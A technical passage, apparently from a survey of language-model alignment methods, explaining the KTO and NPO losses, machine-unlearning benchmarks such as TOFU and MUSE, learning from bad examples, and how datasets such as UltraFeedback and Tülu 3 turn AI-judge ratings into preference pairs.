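Calculating z₀ properly would mean sampling new responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt. With four examples, the mismatched pairs are (x₁, y₂), (x₂, y₃), (x₃, y₄) and (x₄, y₁). It averages their log-ratios and replaces the average with 0 if it is negative. If the log-ratios are 0.8, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.3 for all four examples.

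Pairing the responses with their own prompts would give a worse estimate, because people often selected those responses for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios are extreme. The mismatched pairs require an extra pass through the network and a batch of at least two examples.

The estimate is biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, because mismatched responses, such as a recipe in reply to a tax question, are not typical of what the policy would write. But it does reflect changes that apply across prompts. If the policy learns to favour a cheerful opening whatever the prompt, the log-ratios of mismatched responses also rise, which raises z₀, and the loss hardly improves. They argue that this forces the model to learn what makes a particular response desirable. The argument is loose, since z₀ never changes the direction of a step.

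Before running KTO, developers often fine-tune the reference model on the same responses that KTO will treat as desirable. In that case, the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero, so they can set z₀ to zero and save the computation. If they skipped this fine-tuning or used other data, Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary.

### One response, one label

Each training example has a prompt, one response and a label marking that response desirable or undesirable. The numbers of desirable and undesirable responses need not match. Developers who have preference pairs can split each pair into two examples, labeling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, since the rejected response may also be a good answer.

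Labelling a single response requires an absolute judgement, and AI judges make these unreliably. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate individual responses ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, and some judges gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

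When the two labels are not equally common, the weights can compensate. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights such that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

With 1,000 desirable examples, 10,000 undesirable examples and λ_U = 1, the ratio is λ_D / 10, so λ_D should be between 10 and 15. Each desirable response then has 10 to 15 times the weight of an undesirable one.

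They found this range by experiment. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on subsets of three older preference collections, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses. Neither ratio is what the theory behind the method would suggest, because loss aversion would put more weight on the undesirable side. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks, most of which reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for a task such as preventing toxic output.

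### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first gave KTO the same data as DPO, splitting each preference pair into one response marked good and one marked bad. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion, then used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with those in the fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without prior fine-tuning made the Llama models ramble and invent whole conversations, whereas KTO kept responses at roughly their usual length.

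The most cited results come from training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains varied reasoning tasks. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares the model's responses to open-ended requests with a competitor's.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
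| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, and it kept most of that lead when trained on half the data, using only one response from each pair. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, DPO scored higher, at 36.5 to KTO's 31.2.

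In the lower rows, KTO loses 11 points of its 13.5-point advantage when it uses log σ, DPO's value function, so the shape of the loss seems to matter far more here than whether the data comes in pairs. The evidence for the reference point is weaker. All the GSM8K scores in this experiment are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used only 200 problems, and a 4-point drop on so few could easily be chance. KTO's score also varied with its settings, from 54.0 with β = 0.01 to 43.0 with λ_D = 2.

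Two further experiments tested whether KTO depends on data that originally came in pairs. In the first, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and set λ_D to 13.33. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. In the second, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, and kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to the human-written ones 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. These differences are within the margin of error. The gap between methods was larger with human judges, who preferred KTO's responses to the human-written ones 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, over 214 comparisons each.

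The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the one in the table initially solved only 39% of the school problems. The 13.5-point lead there is weak evidence about models that already solve most of them. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also complicates any comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default for both methods, but later found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate. If KTO's rate is too high, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses both fall, which is the same problem DPO has.

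### Contradictory labels and hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's better performance than DPO on the same data, despite discarding the pairing, partly to how the two losses treat an example that the policy gets badly wrong. The table gives the weight of a training step, leaving out β and λ. For DPO, the input is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. For KTO, it is β(r − z₀) for a desirable response, with the sign reversed for an undesirable one.

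| Input | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (badly wrong) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 (well learned) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

KTO barely updates on the examples that produce DPO's largest updates. This helps when those examples are mislabeled, which is common in real feedback. But some may be difficult rather than mislabeled, and the model may then never learn what it needs from them. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. For a desirable response 40 below the reference point, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 changes the sigmoid's input from −4 to −0.8, and the update more than doubles even though it is also multiplied by the smaller β.

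Their Theorem 4.3 concerns raters who contradict one another. Suppose a share p of them, more than half, prefer response y_a to y_b, and the rest prefer y_b. DPO's ideal margin of log( p / (1 − p) ) then means that

π(y_a|x) / π(y_b|x) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β) × π_ref(y_a|x) / π_ref(y_b|x)

If the reference model favours y_b, the minority's choice, strongly enough, the optimal policy under DPO's objective still produces y_b more often than y_a. When KTO is given the same judgements as separate labels, every step makes y_a more likely relative to y_b. The proof in the paper's revised version assumes that λ_D and λ_U are equal, that y_a and y_b are the only possible responses, and that z₀ stays fixed during the step.

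With β = 0.1 and a majority of 60%, the first factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The minority's choice stays more likely than the majority's only if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as likely. A ratio that large is plausible for whole responses, since six extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make a response 64 times less likely.

Still, the theorem compares where DPO ends up with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards y_a, multiplying its odds by 58 in this case, but it stops at a compromise between the votes and the reference model, which is the purpose of the KL penalty. In the proof, KTO's loss keeps falling as y_a gains, whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so KTO never stops moving towards y_a, although its steps shrink. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness. Unequal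 weights also remove the guarantee. If λ_D is 1.5 times λ_U and the majority is 55%, KTO pushes both responses up.

A second argument, Theorem 4.2, starts from the fact that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the ideal policy, but does change the subjective values if the reference point stays fixed. A model can therefore fit people's choices well without giving them the most value, which the researchers think may explain why human judges favoured KTO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did. The argument depends heavily on the fixed reference point, because if the reference point is an average reward, as in the definition of the family, it rises by the same constant and the values do not change.

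*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* gives more cautious advice than its main results would suggest. It recommends KTO for data already labelled good or bad, especially if one label is much rarer. For preference pairs, it predicts that DPO will do better if the data has little noise and few contradictions, and that KTO will do better otherwise.

### Later comparisons

Researchers have since compared the two methods on newer models, and neither is consistently better. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train three models on the same 31,060 pairs of culturally appropriate and inappropriate responses for 22 Arab countries, half in English and half in Arabic. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 5 for cultural fit, general quality and literacy, and the table shows the averages.

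| Model | Language | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 3.40 | 3.78 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 3.15 | 3.59 | 3.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 3.69 | 4.41 | 4.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 3.98 | 4.02 | 4.38 |
| Jais-7B | English | 3.74 | 4.53 | 3.69 |
| Jais-7B | Arabic | 3.54 | 4.31 | 3.77 |

When a judge rates the writing, KTO scores higher than DPO on Qwen, but DPO scores much higher on Jais, a model built for Arabic. On a multiple-choice test of the same cultural knowledge, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on both models. The choice of method seems to affect how a judge rates the writing more than what the model knows.

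In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that models trained with DPO and KTO had specialised heavily in the kind of text they were trained on. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit data, trained it on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and then tested it on news articles. An AI judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 90% of the time on Reddit but 58% on news. For KTO the figures were 81% and 51%.

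The KTO models scored higher on safety than the DPO models. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on pairs of responses to prompts about cybercrime, without supervised fine-tuning first, and tested it on prompts about violence. An automatic filter passed 76.5% of the KTO model's responses as safe and 58.1% of the DPO model's. In another test, OLMo reached 95.6% after supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's responses. Adding DPO, with those responses as the chosen ones, lowered the figure to 63.1%, whereas adding KTO left it above 95%. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop in refusals after DPO training.

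KTO is not clearly the safer method in general. On Llama-3.1-8B, 70.5% of responses to prompts about violence were safe when KTO came first, but only 35.5% were safe when it followed supervised fine-tuning on the cybercrime data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to the new domain matters more than the choice of loss.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in tokens over many passes rather than writing from left to right. Nobody can compute the exact probability of such a model's responses, so the researchers estimated a lower bound on it instead. They also replaced the mismatched pairs with a simpler reference point, the average estimated log-ratio of the batch's own responses, which needs no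 extra computation.

An AI judge preferred the trained model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct with KTO, to the original 65.9% of the time on one test set and 62.3% on another. LLaDA-1.5, a version trained with a DPO-style loss, reached 57.2% and 60.3%. Jindal and colleagues note that the two results are not directly comparable, because LLaDA-1.5 was trained on about 350,000 pairs from a different source. Their tests of KTO itself are more informative. Using the batch average as a reference point, instead of having none, raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points in three settings, which is better evidence for using a reference point than the GSM8K result. They also removed examples of one label at a time and adjusted the weights to compensate. Removing desirable examples hurt much more than removing undesirable ones, so reweighting does not fully make up for a shortage of good responses.

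Sampling fresh responses during training may matter more than the choice between DPO and KTO. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss, once on a fixed set of responses from other models and once on responses freshly sampled from the model in training. Fresh responses gave clearly higher win rates with both losses. They then trained on the fixed responses again, but at every step they replaced the reference model with the policy from the step before and limited each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. On good enough data, this closed the gap for both DPO and KTO.

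The limits come from the way people distort probabilities, overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes, which the original KTO left out. But most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, so the result is stronger evidence that keeping a fixed reference model from before training hurts performance than that modeling human perception helps.

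## NPO, which learns from bad examples alone

Sometimes a developer knows what a model should stop producing but has no better responses to put in its place. For example, a person may want their private details removed, or a publisher may object that the model reproduces a book. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced NPO for this kind of removal, which researchers call machine unlearning.

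### Gradient ascent and why it fails

The forget set contains the examples a model should unlearn, and the retain set contains examples on which its behavior should not change. The ideal result is the model that developers would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set. Retraining for every deletion request costs far too much, so unlearning methods fine-tune the existing model and try to match the retrained one.

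The obvious method is to run supervised fine-tuning backwards. Fine-tuning lowers −log π(y|x), so gradient ascent instead lowers

loss = log π(y|x)

averaged over the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no minimum, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Nor do the steps get weaker. The push against a response is as strong when the model has long stopped producing it as it was at the start, and because all responses depend on the same parameters, the continued pushing damages everything else the model writes.

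Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero. Forgetting also got worse after a brief improvement, because a model that writes gibberish behaves nothing like one that never saw the data. Rafailov and colleagues had a similar problem with unlikelihood training.

### The NPO loss

The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βr_w − βr_l), where r_w and r_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues treat each forget example as a rejected response with no chosen partner and drop r_w. With r for the log-ratio of the bad response, this gives

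loss = −(2/β) log σ(−βr) = (2/β) log( 1 + ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^β )

averaged over the forget set. Dropping r_w has the same effect as pairing every bad response with an imaginary chosen one whose probability never changes. The loss cannot fall below zero, which it approaches as the bad response's probability vanishes.

The gradient is that of gradient ascent, ∇ log π(y|x), multiplied by a weight:

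weight = 2 π(y|x)^β / ( π(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β ) = 2σ(βr)

With β = 0.1, the weight and the loss change as follows.

| Change in log-probability of the bad response | Gradient ascent weight | NPO weight | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent and then eases off, separately for each example.

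The constant β determines how quickly the gradient's weight shrinks as r falls. When β is small, log(1 + e^(βr)) is approximately log 2 + βr/2, so the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + r. The first term is a constant, and r differs from log π(y|x) only by the reference model's fixed log-probability. NPO therefore becomes gradient ascent as β goes to 0. At β = 0.01, the weight is still 0.76 when r has fallen to −50.

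NPO is also closely related to KTO. If KTO's reference point is set to zero and its value function to log σ, its loss for an undesirable response is the NPO loss, apart from scale.

The reference model has a narrower role in NPO than in RLHF. NPO's loss uses it only in the log-ratio for the bad response, so it makes the trained model forget that response more slowly but does not directly limit how far the model drifts on other prompts.

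### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a model away from its starting parameters far more slowly than gradient ascent does. After t steps, the distance grows in proportion to log t under NPO and in proportion to t under gradient ascent.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each step at full weight lowers the bad response's log-probability by 1. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent would have lowered it by 1,000, and NPO with β = 0.1 by about 53. After 10,000 steps, the reductions would be 10,000 and about 76.

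The theorem covers a much simpler case than a language model. It applies to two-class logistic regression with no more forget examples than input dimensions, and with inputs almost at right angles to one another, so that unlearning one example barely affects the others. In a language model, this interference between examples is the main difficulty. Even in the simple case, NPO never stops diverging, so the theorem supports only the claim that NPO delays collapse.

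### The TOFU benchmark

The main test of NPO used *TOFU*, a benchmark from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning on these 4,000 answers. The task is then to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists these forget sets as 40, 200 and 400 questions.

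Model utility measures what the model still knows. It uses three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Each set gives three scores: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a comparison of right with wrong answers. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so any score near zero pulls it towards zero.

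Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one fine-tuned without the forget set. For each forgotten question, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. One question asks what genre an invented author writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one has 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model remembers. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, then compares the distribution of truth ratios with that of the retrained model. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

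This standard is lenient because a high p-value means the test found no difference, which is easier to achieve with 40 questions than with 400. The p-value also does not measure the degree of similarity, so 0.9 is not clearly better than 0.6.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two variants that also used the retain set, and fine-tuning on answers such as "I do not know the answer". None passed the test at 1%. On the larger forget sets, models with high forget quality had become unusable, and one answered a question about an author's career with "running running running".

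### NPO's results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-chat with ten passes through the forget set and five random seeds. They ran NPO alone and with extra loss terms to preserve the model's other behaviour. The most important extra term is the retain loss, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the retain set.

At 1%, some of the older methods passed, and all three versions of NPO had nearly perfect forget quality. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's utility. These results use the epoch where each method's forget quality peaked, which if anything favours gradient ascent, because its peak is brief. At 1%, gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then declined sharply, whereas NPO levelled off.

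The comparison included DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen response and the true answer as the rejected one. It also included a version of KTO that differs from NPO only in its reference point, which it estimates from the log-ratios of "I don't know" answers. Both failed the test at 5% and 10%, with or without a retain loss. The DPO models also tended to answer common-sense questions with "I don't know".

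The measure puts methods that teach refusal at a disadvantage, because a model never trained on an invented author makes up a plausible answer instead of refusing. NPO with a retain loss also wrote fluent sentences with the wrong details. A developer who wants the model to decline to answer has less reason to prefer NPO. In a smaller experiment with a synthetic classification task, DPO with a retain loss also avoided collapse, although NPO with a retain loss gave the best balance between forgetting and retention.

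Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 when the two losses had equal weights. It passed at 50% when the retain loss had five times the weight of the NPO loss, and at 90% with twelve times the weight, with utility above 0.55 both times. But for all these larger sets, they measured forget quality only on the questions from the standard 10% set. Weighting the retain loss so heavily also brings the method closer to simply fine-tuning on the remaining data.

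### The need for examples to keep

NPO's loss needs only bad examples, but its strongest results needed a retain set as well. The full objective is

NPO loss on the forget set + λ × (−log π(y|x) averaged over the retain set)

where λ is the weight of the retain loss. The supervision is therefore a set of bad examples plus ordinary text that the model should still be able to produce. Later work often uses this combination. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), for instance, adds the retain loss to make training more stable and protect useful knowledge.

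The retain loss also improves forgetting. On the 10% task, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased both forget quality and utility, and forget quality fell only when λ exceeded 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. They also found that a moderate KL divergence from the original model on the forget set works better than a large one, so deliberately maximising that divergence is probably a mistake.

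TOFU makes the retain set unusually easy to obtain. The set consists of answers about other invented authors, in the same style and from the same source, and the model used for comparison was fine-tuned on them. Maini and colleagues expect suitable retain sets to be hard to find in real applications. They found that damage is worst on material close to the forget set, so a general collection of web text may not protect the material most at risk.

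Even on TOFU, the protection is partial. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) tested NPO with a retain loss on the 5% task. After unlearning, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for the remaining invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47. The combined utility score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 because answers about real authors and general facts hardly changed.

### Forgetting harmless words

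Most of the words in a forget example don't contain the information to be forgotten. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words carry the fact, but NPO lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the damage to the model to this in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. In their run of the 5% task, NPO reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11.

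They sorted the words of each answer into unwanted and general ones, either by asking GPT-4 or by masking one word at a time and counting it as general if a small language model could guess it from context. Applying NPO to the unwanted words alone helped, but utility still fell by 74%, because the general words became less likely even though the loss no longer targeted them.

The paper's own method, targeted preference optimisation, makes two changes. It adds a supervised loss on the general words, which works like a retain set taken from inside the forget examples. It also acts on the unwanted words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A model can lower a word's probability by raising the scores of all the other words, which distorts the rest of its output, so the loss on unwanted words rewards only a drop in their own scores. The method was about as effective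 as NPO at forgetting and preserved most of the model's utility.

The NPO loss does not specify which responses should gain the probability that a bad one loses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined this on the 5% task with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Every ten steps, they checked whether an NPO update made the responses that the model gave at the end of training more likely. It did at every checkpoint, so the model moved steadily towards particular replacements that nobody had supplied. An earlier analysis that they cite found that a single step against a response moves probability to whatever alternatives the model already favours, so the quality of the replacements depends on what the model would otherwise have written.

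When Wang and colleagues applied the same measurement to DPO, they found no such steady effect from the rejected responses. On prompts like those in training, the chosen responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. On somewhat different prompts, the rejected responses at first moved the model away from those answers, and moved it towards them only later in training. The effect of bad examples in NPO is therefore a poor guide to their effect in DPO.

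### Variants without a reference model

Fan and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers who developed NPO, argue that the reference model doesn't reliably show how much forgetting an example needs. NPO trains the model to make every response much less likely than it was before, whether the model had memorised it thoroughly or barely knew it. The weight is close to 1 for every example at the start, so NPO begins as gradient ascent, and they saw much of the loss in utility during this stage. Long answers also have a disproportionate influence at this stage, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. On the 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half.

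Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

loss = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is an optional margin, usually 0. The weight now depends on how likely the response is at present, not on how far its probability has fallen, and each example's push is divided by its length.

With a retain loss, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58 on the 5% task, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. This is weak evidence that SimNPO is better, since both p-values are far above the threshold and the utilities are almost the same. The difference was larger on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. Before unlearning the books, the model scored 67.0 on questions about material it was supposed to keep. Afterward, it scored 48.3 with SimNPO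 and 23.7 with NPO.

Removing the reference model also removes a restraint on how far training moves the model from its original state. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss. The two accounts conflict, and the better choice probably depends on the data and how carefully a developer tunes each method.

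### Removed or only suppressed

A model trained with a gentler loss may forget less thoroughly. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) used a gradient-based measure and found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does. Fan and colleagues' MUSE results on news articles show what can remain after unlearning. The first column measures how closely the model reproduces the articles it should forget, and the other two measure how well it answers questions about the forgotten and retained material.

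| Model | Reproducing forgotten text | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO almost eliminated word-for-word copying, reducing it well below the retrained model's level, but the model could still answer most of the questions it could answer before. This makes sense because the loss lowers the probability of particular strings of text and only indirectly affects other ways of stating the same fact. The result may be good enough for a copyright complaint about copied passages, but it is not good enough for private or dangerous information.

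Forgotten material can also come back. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set, and forget quality declined during this training, faster for NPO than for SimNPO. NPO was especially vulnerable when that fifth consisted of the shortest answers, which it had forgotten least well. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, September 2026) found that even when unlearning fully suppresses the answers, an outsider can often work out what developers made the model forget.

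### Learning from bad examples outside unlearning

Bad examples are also useful for general safety training, where human labellers often recognise a harmful response more reliably than they recognise a good one. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that many of the preferred responses in safety datasets were themselves toxic, so DPO trains the model towards them. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), discards the human-chosen responses and has the model generate replacements:

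loss = −log σ( β × (average log-ratio of K self-generated responses) − α × (log-ratio of the bad response) )

The average is taken over K = 11 self-generated responses, so a single harmful one has little effect. These responses also keep the model close to text it can already write, which is roughly what a retain set does in unlearning.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored harmfulness, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. Ties do not count as wins, so a win rate below 50% does not mean the model got worse.

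| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent on bad responses | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | 32.4% |
| D²O without self-generated responses | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| DPO with self-generated responses as the chosen ones | −2.97 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D²O, responses generated without special instructions | 1.09 | 21.8% |

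Without the self-generated responses, D²O's loss is the same as NPO's apart from scale. This version did about as well as DPO on the human pairs, which supports the view that the human-chosen responses were adding little. Adding self-generated responses improved the results a lot, but only when the responses were good. Duan and colleagues produced them by giving the model instructions that included moral guidance, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared without those instructions, as the last row shows. D²O therefore doesn't need humans to label good responses, but it still needs a source of them. It also made the model somewhat less helpful, as measured by a second reward model. Both reward models were trained on the same dataset that supplied the training examples.

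Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive a different objective from probabilistic inference. They start by asking what distribution the reference model's responses would have if one kept only the successful ones. It is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × P(success), and since P(success) is 1 − P(failure), it can be estimated from failures alone. The resulting objective is

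minimise: (average log π(y|x) over bad responses) + β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is gradient ascent. The second is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over responses the reference model would write, and becomes large if the policy makes any of them much less likely. It therefore protects the model's behavior outside the bad examples, which the reference model in NPO does not do.

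The four-response example shows how the two terms balance. The reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose a labeller marks C and D as bad. Bad responses then make up 60% of the model's output, and the derivation sets β to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The best policy removes C and D and scales up the rest, giving A 0.25 and B 0.75. With β = 3, it only reduces C to 0.27 and D to 0.13. Whatever the value of β, A and B keep their original ratio of one to three, although A has the higher reward, because bad examples alone cannot show which acceptable response is best.

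Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the KL term was essential when learning from failures alone. On simulated control tasks, this needed a β above 1, and without the term the policy could quickly collapse. Learning from successes alone worked at any β they tried.

Their clearest evidence that failures are useful comes from a robot that stacks blocks. Training it to imitate all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, gave an average reward of 24. Adding a term that favoured actions labelled as good raised the reward only to 26, while adding one that penalised actions labelled as bad raised it to 77. Using both terms gave 93. They acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

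They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts, sampling four responses to each and labelling the two with the lowest reward-model scores as bad. Training on the bad responses alone raised the reward as long as β was high enough. Training on both the good and bad responses raised it faster, but that model was the first to over-optimise. GPT-4 judged its responses against the original model's, and its win rate began to fall partway through training.

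## Pairs built from an AI judge's ratings

Many public DPO datasets use labels from a language model that rates each response. Researchers then turn the ratings into pairs.

### From sixteen ratings to one pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later datasets and supplied the data for several experiments described above. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote one response each, giving 255,864 responses in total. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B.

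The pool includes models of several sizes from the same family, so that the same writing style appears in both better and worse responses. If the good responses all came from one model, the policy could learn that model's habits, such as frequent headings, instead of what made the responses good.

GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions defined each score and required a reason for each rating. It rated all four responses to a prompt together to keep the standard consistent.

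That makes sixteen numbers per prompt, and DPO can use none of them directly. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, averaged each response's four ratings, marked the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They preferred a random pick to the worst response because it gives more varied and more difficult pairs. In this invented example, A is the chosen response:

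| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

If the random pick is B, DPO trains the model towards the less truthful of two good responses because its rating is a quarter of a point higher. If the pick is D, the gap is eleven times as wide, but the label is the same.

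Tunstall and colleagues used these pairs to train Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B that they had first fine-tuned on about 200,000 generated conversations. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta trained with RLHF on human comparisons, scored 6.86. Llama 2 Chat did slightly better on AlpacaEval, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%.

In a shorter set of runs, DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, while further supervised fine-tuning on only the top-rated responses lowered it to 6.19. Learning from the contrast within pairs therefore helped, while imitating the top-rated responses did not. In Pan and colleagues' later comparison, the two approaches gave similar results. But GPT-4 rated the training data and scored both tests, so some of Zephyr's gain may come from producing the kind of response GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues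 acknowledge this bias, and they found Zephyr much weaker than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the same procedure on a larger scale for Tülu 3, its family of open models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes updating the pool of models, having GPT-4o rate the responses on the same four aspects, and again pairing the response that had the highest average rating with a random lower-rated one. For some prompts, one of the two responses came from the Tülu model itself, after supervised fine-tuning. The final data had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

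The developers tested several of these choices separately:

- **The judge.** They had five models rate the same responses to 10,000 prompts. The average benchmark score after DPO ranged only from 56.6, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, to 57.3 with GPT-4o.
- **More pairs per prompt.** Four rated responses can form up to six pairs. Using these extra combinations expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, but the average score hardly changed. Adding new prompts did help.
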